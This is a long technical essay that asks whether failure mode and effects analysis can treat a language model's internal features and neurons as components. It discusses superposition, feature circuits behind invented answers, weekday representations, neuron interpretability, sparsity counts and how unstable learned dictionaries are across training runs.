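| Absent | a* is positive, a is zero | A feature for dangerous mixtures stays off when a user describes one | A valve that does not open |
| Spurious | a* is zero, a is positive | A feature for "I know this" comes on for a question the model can't answer | A part that operates without a command |
| Wrong strength | Both are positive, but too far apart | The same feature comes on too weakly to have any effect | A resistor that drifts |
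| Mislabelled | a follows a different property from the one in the label | A feature labelled "true" responds to whatever sounds familiar | A wrong value on the drawing |
| Misread | a equals a*, but later units respond wrongly to it | The model recognises a danger and does not act on it | A good part with a bad connection |

A mislabelled feature may work perfectly, since the error is in the worksheet. Mislabelling is still the most damaging entry on the list, because it makes the feature's other rows wrong too. It is also a realistic risk. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that the internal states of language models reflect patterns of knowledge recall and do not encode whether a statement is true. If they are right, any feature labelled "true" is mislabelled.

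If another part of the network misreads a feature, an engineer would probably blame that part or the connection to it. An analyst would therefore have to decide whether to give connections their own rows in the table, and there are far more connections than features.

The analysis needs no row for intermittent failure, which is on the Department of Defense's list. A trained network computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input, so a feature that seems to fail at random is failing on certain inputs that the analyst has not yet identified.

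### A worked case: the invented paper

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku admits ignorance on some questions and makes up answers to others. They began with a name the model doesn't know. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards such guesses because sentences like this usually end with a sport. When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

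In the graph for the chat version, features for sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active in nearly every chat activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". In that graph, features related to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

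To test this account, the researchers switched on the known-answer and known-entity features for the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features for the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

They then looked at an error that the model makes on its own. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing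 them made the "can't answer" features substantially stronger, and eventually the model declined to answer.

An analyst could enter these results in a worksheet as follows:

| Item and function | Failure mode | Next level | End effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer and known-entity features: cancel the default refusal when the model has the fact | Spurious: on for a familiar name when the model lacks the fact | They inhibit "can't answer" | Model invents an answer | Occurs naturally for Karpathy. Switching them on for Batson also causes it, and more activation has more effect |
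| Same | Absent: off when the model has the fact | "Can't answer" stays on | Model hedges or declines needlessly | Suppressing known-answer features for Jordan sometimes causes hedging |
| Unfamiliar-name features: strengthen the refusal for unknown people | Spurious: on for a famous name | They should strengthen "can't answer" | Predicted: needless refusal | Switching them on for Jordan did not cause a refusal |
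| "Can't answer" features: start a refusal when the model lacks the fact | Absent: off when the model lacks the fact | Nothing outweighs the features that suggest an answer | Model invents an answer | Most interventions on these features fit the account |

The first row is useful for FMEA because it includes a part, the way the part's failure leads to a false statement, and a possible place to add a check. The output alone would not reveal the error, because the title the model gave belongs to a real paper in Karpathy's field. The weaker activation of the known-answer features might reveal it if a threshold can separate cases like Karpathy's from cases like Jordan's, but two prompts aren't enough to establish that. As with the O-ring, the severity depends on the use, since an invented paper may waste a student's afternoon, while an invented drug dose could kill a patient.

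In the third row, the experiment contradicted the diagram's prediction. Lindsey and colleagues report this, and add that their interventions had to be quite strong relative to the features' natural activations. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The known-answer features therefore pass the first three of Craver's tests but do not clearly meet the matching condition. The unfamiliar-name features fail the second test, because stimulating them on the Jordan prompt produced no refusal. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, although a feature's activation never naturally goes below zero. An analyst, however, needs to know what happens when a feature is wrong by a realistic amount.

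In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mechanism by using sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma models. They identified directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the model decline questions about known entities and invent details about unknown ones. They also found that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, which suggests a second route by which the failure could spread.

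The case was also favourable, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Who decides what a feature is for?

The first row lists the known-entity features as failing on the Karpathy prompt, but whether they failed depends on what their job is. The model did recognise Karpathy's name. If the features' job is to signal a familiar name, they worked, and the fault is a misread feature, because later parts of the network treat a familiar name as a known answer. If their job is to signal that the model has the requested fact, they came on when they shouldn't have, and the fault is a spurious feature. The activations are the same on both readings, but an engineer would look for the repair in different places.

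A resistor's failure is easy to define because its intended value is on the drawing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the normal practice in safety engineering, in which requirements state what effects a system must have on its surroundings and a specification states how the system will achieve them. Engineers can break the specification down into one for each component. They then check the finished system against the specification, largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Nobody wrote a specification for a trained feature, so researchers infer its function from what it does.

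This inference can easily become circular. Suppose a feature activates for 95 famous athletes and five unknown people with famous-sounding names. An analyst could describe it as "detects famous athletes" and record five failures, or as "detects famous-sounding names" and record none. The more closely the description fits the feature's behaviour, the fewer failures the analyst can record, down to none if the fit is perfect.

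One option is to start from what the whole model should do. Craver and colleagues point out that every mechanism is a mechanism for something. A worm has mechanisms for turning, feeding and so on, but no mechanism of the worm as such. If the developer requires the model to decline when it lacks a fact, whatever cancels the refusal should act only when the fact is available. By that standard, the combination of features and connections failed on Karpathy, however one labels its pieces. This resembles the functional approach to FMEA, in which the analyst works down from the required outputs. Starting from the requirement gives the feature a purpose independent of its own behaviour, but it doesn't identify which piece of the combination is at fault.

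Training after a feature forms can also change its function. Ferrando and colleagues found directions using existing autoencoders for the base model, the version before chat training, and these directions also control refusals in the chat model. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. An analyst who copied the function column from the base model's worksheet would miss the feature's most important effect, its control of refusals.

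An analyst can fill in the column despite both difficulties. They can write a feature's description using one set of texts and test it on another, or ask developers to state which behaviour each important group of features should support. The entry is still a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, and "failure" means a departure from that hypothesis.

### Harm without a failed part

FMEA examines how parts fail, but some accidents happen without any part failing. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from "unsafe interactions among components that have not failed". Their examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Engineers expected the sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's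 requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In a milder case, a car rental company fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and tow trucks had to clear the decks.

Leveson and Thomas say that methods like FMEA work only if components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and interact in ways that an analyst can study one pair of components at a time. Transformers don't fit these assumptions well. A unit with a threshold may stay inactive when it receives either of two inputs alone but activate when it receives both, so an analyst who studied the unit with each input separately would miss the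 effect. A transformer generating text also takes its own earlier output as input, which is a feedback loop.

A network can do harm even when none of its parts has failed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed "Pickleball" outside the chat format, its units were presumably doing what the first stage of training had rewarded. A model might also lack a connection it needs. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either product alone. A less careful model could recognise both chemicals correctly and write the advertisement anyway, because nothing in it connects the two to the gas. A worksheet that lists only existing parts would omit this missing connection. If a misaligned model has features for a harmful persona, those features do harm when they work normally.

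A defender of FMEA can fairly reply that each of these is a failure at a higher level. The circuit that should refuse dangerous requests has failed, even if every feature in it behaves as trained. The functional approach would record this failure, but the analyst would then be listing required behaviours, which can be done without features. The defender can also tighten the specification, so that the lander's software counts as failing if it doesn't ignore signals from unfolding legs. But someone has to think of that requirement first, and the engineers thought of it only after the crash.

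Engineers also never relied on FMEA alone. Leveson and Thomas recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe interactions and missing constraints as well as failed parts, and an analyst could use both methods. Evidence from aviation is mixed on how much FMEA would then contribute. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, and that investigators attribute all of these accidents to the requirements themselves. This suggests that a perfect worksheet of internal units would still miss a large share of a network's hazards. However, their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, and FMEA is designed to record that kind of failure.

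### The argument for internal components

The strongest claim for internal units is that an assessor could use them, as one uses the drawings of a circuit board, to conclude that the analyst has missed no hazard of a certain kind. That claim depends on five premises.

1. **Existence.** The network computes with discrete units that each have a describable role.
2. **Identity.** The method finds the same units each time researchers run it.
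3. **Coverage.** The units account for the network's behaviour, with nothing important left over.
4. **Localization.** Each failure of the network comes from a deviation in one or a few units.
5. **Traceability.** An analyst can work out the effect of one unit's deviation from the unit and its connections.

Internal units can serve as FMEA components because an analyst who lists the units and the ways each can deviate, then traces the effects, will find every way the network can fail.

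An analyst who establishes that an internal unit exists can fill in the item and function columns of the FMEA worksheet. This takes more than a plausible label, because the function must be definite enough for a departure from it to count as a failure.

The worksheet describes the network only if the units keep their identity from one run of the method to the next. If a second run finds different units, two careful analysts can produce worksheets that disagree, and no one can show that either is wrong. It would also be impossible to compile the kind of record FMD-91 provides for resistors, showing how often a given unit fails.

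Coverage justifies the claim that no part is missing. Even if the rows for the known-answer features were perfect, a hazard could still begin in a part of the computation that the method did not capture.

Localization connects the list of parts to the list of failures. A harm that occurs without a failed part is a counterexample to it. The restriction to "one or a few" also matters, because without it the worksheet soon becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons form about 679 million pairs.

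The analyst can fill in the effect columns by tracing each deviation to its effects. Without a way to do this, the analyst has to run the model on many prompts to test each deviation, and learns only about those prompts. Traces can also be wrong. In the row for unfamiliar-name features, for example, the trace looked right on the diagram but failed in the experiment.

Some premises matter more than others. If only coverage or localization fails, the analyst still has useful rows but can't claim that the worksheet is complete. If traceability fails, the worksheet becomes a list of things to test. If existence or identity fails, there is no stable list of parts.

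## Superposition, distributed representation and whether neurons are the parts

The existence premise would be easiest to satisfy if each neuron had one job that an analyst could write in the function column. Most interpretability researchers gave up on this idea in the early 2020s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still gives the standard view that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition. If it is right, the parts of the network are overlapping directions, and an analyst has to ask whether they are separate enough to have their own rows. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had dismissed neurons too early.

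### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition was only a conjecture until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks. They published the study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers present much of their work. Each network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter vector h, and tries to recover the list:

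h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature, b is a set of biases, and Iᵢ is the importance of an error on feature i.

With five features and only two numbers in h, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

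Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The overlap of two unit-length directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for other pairs. The network reads out a feature by multiplying h by the feature's direction, so each active feature adds its overlap with every other feature to that feature's readout. The table shows the readouts before the bias and the ReLU when every active feature has the value 1.

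| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2, neighbours | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3, not neighbours | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two false readings in the first row, although it lowers feature 1 to 0.69. In the second row, the same bias gives exactly the right answer. In the third row, it gives zero for features 1 and 3, which are active, and 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive.

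A better readout could not correct the error in the third row. The directions of features 1 and 3 sum to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. The network is therefore in the same state whether features 1 and 3 are both fully active or feature 2 is active at 0.62, so later layers compute the same output for both inputs.

This persists through training because such inputs are rare. If each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one feature is active on about 33% of inputs. Some pair of non-neighbouring features is active, with no others, on 3.6%. Storing three extra features improves the network's average performance more than the bad combinations reduce it. A safety analyst has the opposite priorities, because well-tested products usually fail under rare combinations of circumstances.

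### How overlap couples the rows

The third row shows two failure modes from the earlier list, with two features absent and one spurious. The input is only unusual, and no part has broken.

Real faults also spread to other features. Suppose an earlier error switches feature 1 on when it should be off. If no other feature is active, features 2 and 5 each receive a false reading of 0.31, which the bias removes. If feature 2 is correctly active, its reading rises from 1 to 1.31. If feature 3 is correctly active, its reading falls from 1 to 0.19 and the feature is lost. The analyst can't write one local effect for "feature 1, spurious", because the effect depends on which other features are active. In the millivolt reader, by contrast, a drifting R1 changes the gain by the same amount whatever the input voltage.

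Elhage and colleagues define a number that could tell an analyst how separate a feature is. It is the squared length of the feature's direction, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. A feature that shares its dimension with nothing else scores 1. A feature in the pentagon scores

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

which is also two dimensions divided among five features.

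The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a larger space the overlaps between features can therefore be small, but each feature overlaps with more others. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by about 0.036, positive or negative. If 64 features are active on a token, as in the dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues used, the other 63 together typically disturb a feature's readout by about √63 × 0.036, or 0.29. That is almost as much as one neighbour does in the pentagon. Trained directions are not random, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

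Superposition would do less harm to an FMEA if the overlaps stayed within small groups, as they did in the toy networks. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features arranged themselves into pairs, triangles, pentagons and similar figures. Many larger arrangements were combinations of small figures in separate subspaces, so the figures did not interfere with each other. Simon would call such a system nearly decomposable, and an analyst could treat each figure as one item. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and may be peculiar to their toy model. They also say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

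The toy network uses the same direction to store a feature and to read it, but a real network need not. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular, and that two different features can have almost the same storage direction. Neither can happen if the storage and reading vectors all have lengths close to one. Where the lengths vary, an analyst would have to record both the direction in which the network writes each feature and the direction in which later layers read it, since a fault could affect either.

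Polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to unrelated things, can occur without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other explanations. In one, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into a layer of two neurons without any overlap, yet both neurons respond to both features. An analyst who found the right directions would get perfectly separate FMEA rows.

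### Concepts that need more than one direction

A direction can hold only one number, the strength of the feature, and some concepts need more than one. For example, the days of the week form a cycle in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the seven days in calendar order around a circle. If the days were evenly spaced, neighbouring days would be 51 degrees apart and overlap by 0.62, twice as much as neighbours in the pentagon. This overlap carries information because it shows that the two days are close.

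Researchers have since found many other shapes:

- *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) describes a two-dimensional surface that combines how long an event lasts with the day on which it starts.
- *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that models place stars and constellations on a sphere, which does not break down into one-dimensional features. It also describes a finding by Gurnee and colleagues about text with a fixed line width. A model that has to decide where to break a line keeps its count of characters on a curve, and attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the width.

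These shapes are probably common, because they come from the statistics of language. How often two months appear near each other in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that this regularity produces a circle in word-embedding models, which turn words into vectors based on which words appear near them. They find that large language models match the prediction. The circle remains even if they remove every sentence that mentions two months.

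A circle that comes from the statistics of text will be there whether or not the network computes with it. Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation, and such a circle would fail Craver's tests for a working part.

If each day has its own row, the rows are also not independent. When the "Tuesday" feature is absent but should be active, the network's state is usually somewhere else on the circle, so the same fault is also a spurious "Monday" or "Wednesday". It makes more sense to list the day of the week as one item, made up of a set of directions, with the failure modes "wrong day" and "no day".

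A small fault affects a component whose state varies continuously, like the needle of a gauge, differently from one that jumps between settings, like a rotary switch. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested which description fits the representation of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved the activation at the weekday token around the ring in equal steps. Their main experiment did this at layer 2 of Llama, in sentences such as "On Tuesday, she missed her train." The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to a small change at layer 2, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, extending outwards like spokes.

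Earlier work had suggested that the space between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tried 22 clock times and found that none moved the activation more than 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the model had to predict an hour, pushing the activation along the ring hardly changed its answer, but a push of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. In almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters, with none in the arcs between them.

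This makes the worksheet easier to fill in, because an analyst could record that a small deviation in the weekday has no effect and that a large one produces a different day. A digital signal line is similar in that it tolerates some noise, and only a larger disturbance flips the bit. However, the model responded more smoothly when the researchers moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output, so the tolerance depends on where the fault occurs. Nobody has shown that the other shapes have the same steps. The character count seems unlikely to have them, since a count has no small set of natural settings.

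### The case that neurons have describable jobs

If features overlap and some need several directions, neurons look attractive as items for the analysis because each neuron's activation is already a separate number. The set of neurons in a trained model is also fixed, whereas a learned dictionary can change with the random seed used to train it. The objection to using neurons was always that nobody could say what most of them do.

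Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, disputes this. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in 2019 helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, from the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

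The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, along with weak tools. With design changes that help deep layers learn, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

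From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron pole is either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

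An analyst could fill in most of the function column if the new estimate is right, but roughly 18,000 to 37,000 items would still have no function listed. That is 2 to 4% of the 917,504 poles in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons with two poles each.

The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the figure varies with how one treats weak activations and is only a rough guide. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and argues that it explains most of the apparent mixtures. This is a plausible account of how neurons develop, but an FMEA also has to define where a neuron's job ends. If the Titanic neuron is weakly active on a story about a ferry, an analyst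 has to decide whether the activation is part of the neuron's job or spurious, and can't decide that from how the neuron developed.

Older networks fit the traditional view better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image model, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neurons reflected what the network does less well and were harder for people to understand. In one MLP layer of a language model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons with clear individual roles and classes about 3,040 others as entangled. These results are compatible with Cammarata's if design and tools make as much difference as the essay claims. They also mean that an analyst has to check whether the neurons in a new model are legible.

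### Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour

A neuron's label is useful in a worksheet only if an analyst can use it to predict when the neuron will be active. Tigges and colleagues test descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Goodfire's companion paper. This mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

In the first test, another model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would be active on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because random text is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject. A passage about Utah would be a harder test for a neuron that detects Colorado. In a second, more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted token by token from its description alone.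 This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best undo, although only for strong activations. They also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which shows an understanding of the neurons that goes beyond a list of past examples.

Tigges and colleagues allow that a neuron can mean more than one thing. They group a neuron's strong activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons they affect. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which an analyst would be more likely to miss. Burnston's argument about parts that change function with context applies well here, so the analyst gives the Colorado neuron one row per mode and notes which inputs lead to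 each.

They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of each token's neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and the descriptions predict these activations best.

That would let an analyst leave most neurons out of the worksheet for any one token, but the 2.9% is an average. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the average loss starts at 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. Every token could have become slightly harder to predict, or 99 tokens in 100 could be unchanged while the loss on the hundredth rises by 5.8, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 330. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for a safety analysis.

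### Facts that many neurons share

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, as well as what activates them. The "John" neuron described earlier shows the difference, because it responds to two unrelated subjects but promotes the same word for both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An analyst can therefore use the same vocabulary for neurons in different layers and describe a neuron's contribution in words in the "next level" column. Shone and Dunlap have begun to use neurons in safety work, such as detecting harmful text.

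In these experiments, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

The parts of a circuit board have clear functions, and losing one often has a clear effect. In a neural network, a neuron can have a clear function even when losing it has no visible effect. Suppose 30 neurons each add 0.1 to the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one, for a total of 3.0. If one stays off, the preference falls to 2.9 and the model gives the same answer. The analyst therefore writes "no end effect" in all 30 rows of the FMEA. In the Department of Defense's formula, β is zero in every row, so the criticality of every failure is also zero. Yet when the model does get a fact wrong, many small deviations must have added up. Analyzing one failure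 at a time will not reveal these combinations, however well the FMEA describes each neuron.

Some behaviours depend on fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses the verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each circuit on faithfulness and on completeness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate the circuit. A completeness score near zero means the rest of the network contains no backup for the behaviour. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better.

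Earlier researchers had found neurons much worse than SAE features, mostly because they compared the features with the MLP's output, whose coordinates have no special meaning. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the network's behavior. Inside the MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues measured there, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than at the MLP's output.

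They then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons. They picked out by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they weakened the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting only the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

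That last neuron fits an ordinary FMEA row because its failure has a predictable effect on the output. The other 234 neurons that the method found are harder to analyze. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections, and on the verb task they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness.

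### How many neurons each prediction needs

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, inneratom-ai kept the most strongly activated neurons on every token, set the others to zero, and found the smallest number it could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

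Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in every dense family.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
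| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Applying the five failure modes listed earlier to each of 286,000 neurons produces 1.43 million rows for one token. The analyst then has to select neurons again for the next token. If they also consider pairs of neurons, there are about 41 billion.

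Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, but they kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. It needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Part of a neuron's apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from receiving only tokens that have already been sorted. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much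 less on the token.

These results are consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because a model can use many neurons that each have a single function. The reply measured how many neurons a prediction needs but did not label them. A labelling study is planned. The counts are upper limits, because keeping the strongest neurons is a crude rule and a better way of choosing them might need fewer.

The gap between 286,000 neurons and the 200 in the verb circuit exists mostly because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues measured only how much more the model favours "have" than "has". They replaced the neurons outside the circuit with their average activations, so whatever the two words have in common could stay at its average. In the sparsity study, the neurons had to reproduce the whole prediction, on any text, with the unused neurons set to zero. An FMEA of one required behaviour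 can therefore be fairly short, while an FMEA of the whole model has to cover closer to 286,000 neurons.

The evidence that neurons meet the existence premise is stronger than it was in 2023. In several recent models, most neurons seem to have a role that a person or another model can describe and test. But this does not give an assessor the readable list of separately failing parts that the premise was meant to provide, because recalling a fact depends on multiple neurons and a large model uses hundreds of thousands of them at a time. The analysis would also need separate rows for attention heads, which none of these counts include.

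### Which texts the evidence comes from

Every description of a neuron depends on the texts used to test the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that Goodfire's conclusions are only as general as its prompts and documents. Researchers originally studied the inside of models to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, so explanations of how models process ordinary text are the least valuable. The post says researchers should repeat the tests on inputs such as patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random strings of words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

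*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) shows how easily this problem can arise even with normal text. A reading of a neuron consists of a set of inputs and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one statement. To find neurons for the "for" loop, a common instruction in computer programs, a researcher shows the model code containing these loops. Test prompts built from templates rarely use the word "for" in any other way, and samples of real text include other uses in uncontrolled amounts. Without those other uses, the researcher can't distinguish a neuron that detects loops from one that detects the word "for".

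As with the feature for famous athletes, what counts as a failure depends on the description. Activation on "a gift for my sister" is spurious if the neuron is described as a loop detector but correct if it is described as a word detector. Engineers have field returns for resistors, and the nearest equivalent for a neuron would be a record of its activations on inputs where the model went wrong. Tigges and colleagues started from ordinary operation instead, and their descriptions are most accurate where a neuron is most strongly active. No one has tested the descriptions well for weak or absent activation, which is how the "can't answer" features failed in the case of the invented paper.

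## Whether learned dictionaries find the same features twice

Unlike a model's set of neurons, a learned dictionary may differ from one training run to the next. If it does, the identity premise fails. Researchers have tested whether dictionaries differ by training the same kind of SAE on the same model several times and comparing the results.

### Two worksheets for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. They therefore used an algorithm that pairs features one to one across runs and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They applied it once to the encoder's input patterns and once to the decoder's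 directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Many of the unshared features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to word fragments, often in languages other than English.

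Suppose two analysts each build a worksheet from a different Llama dictionary. About 39,000 items appear in both, and each worksheet has another 92,000 that the other lacks. With the five failure modes listed earlier, each worksheet has about 655,000 rows, of which 459,000 have no counterpart in the other.

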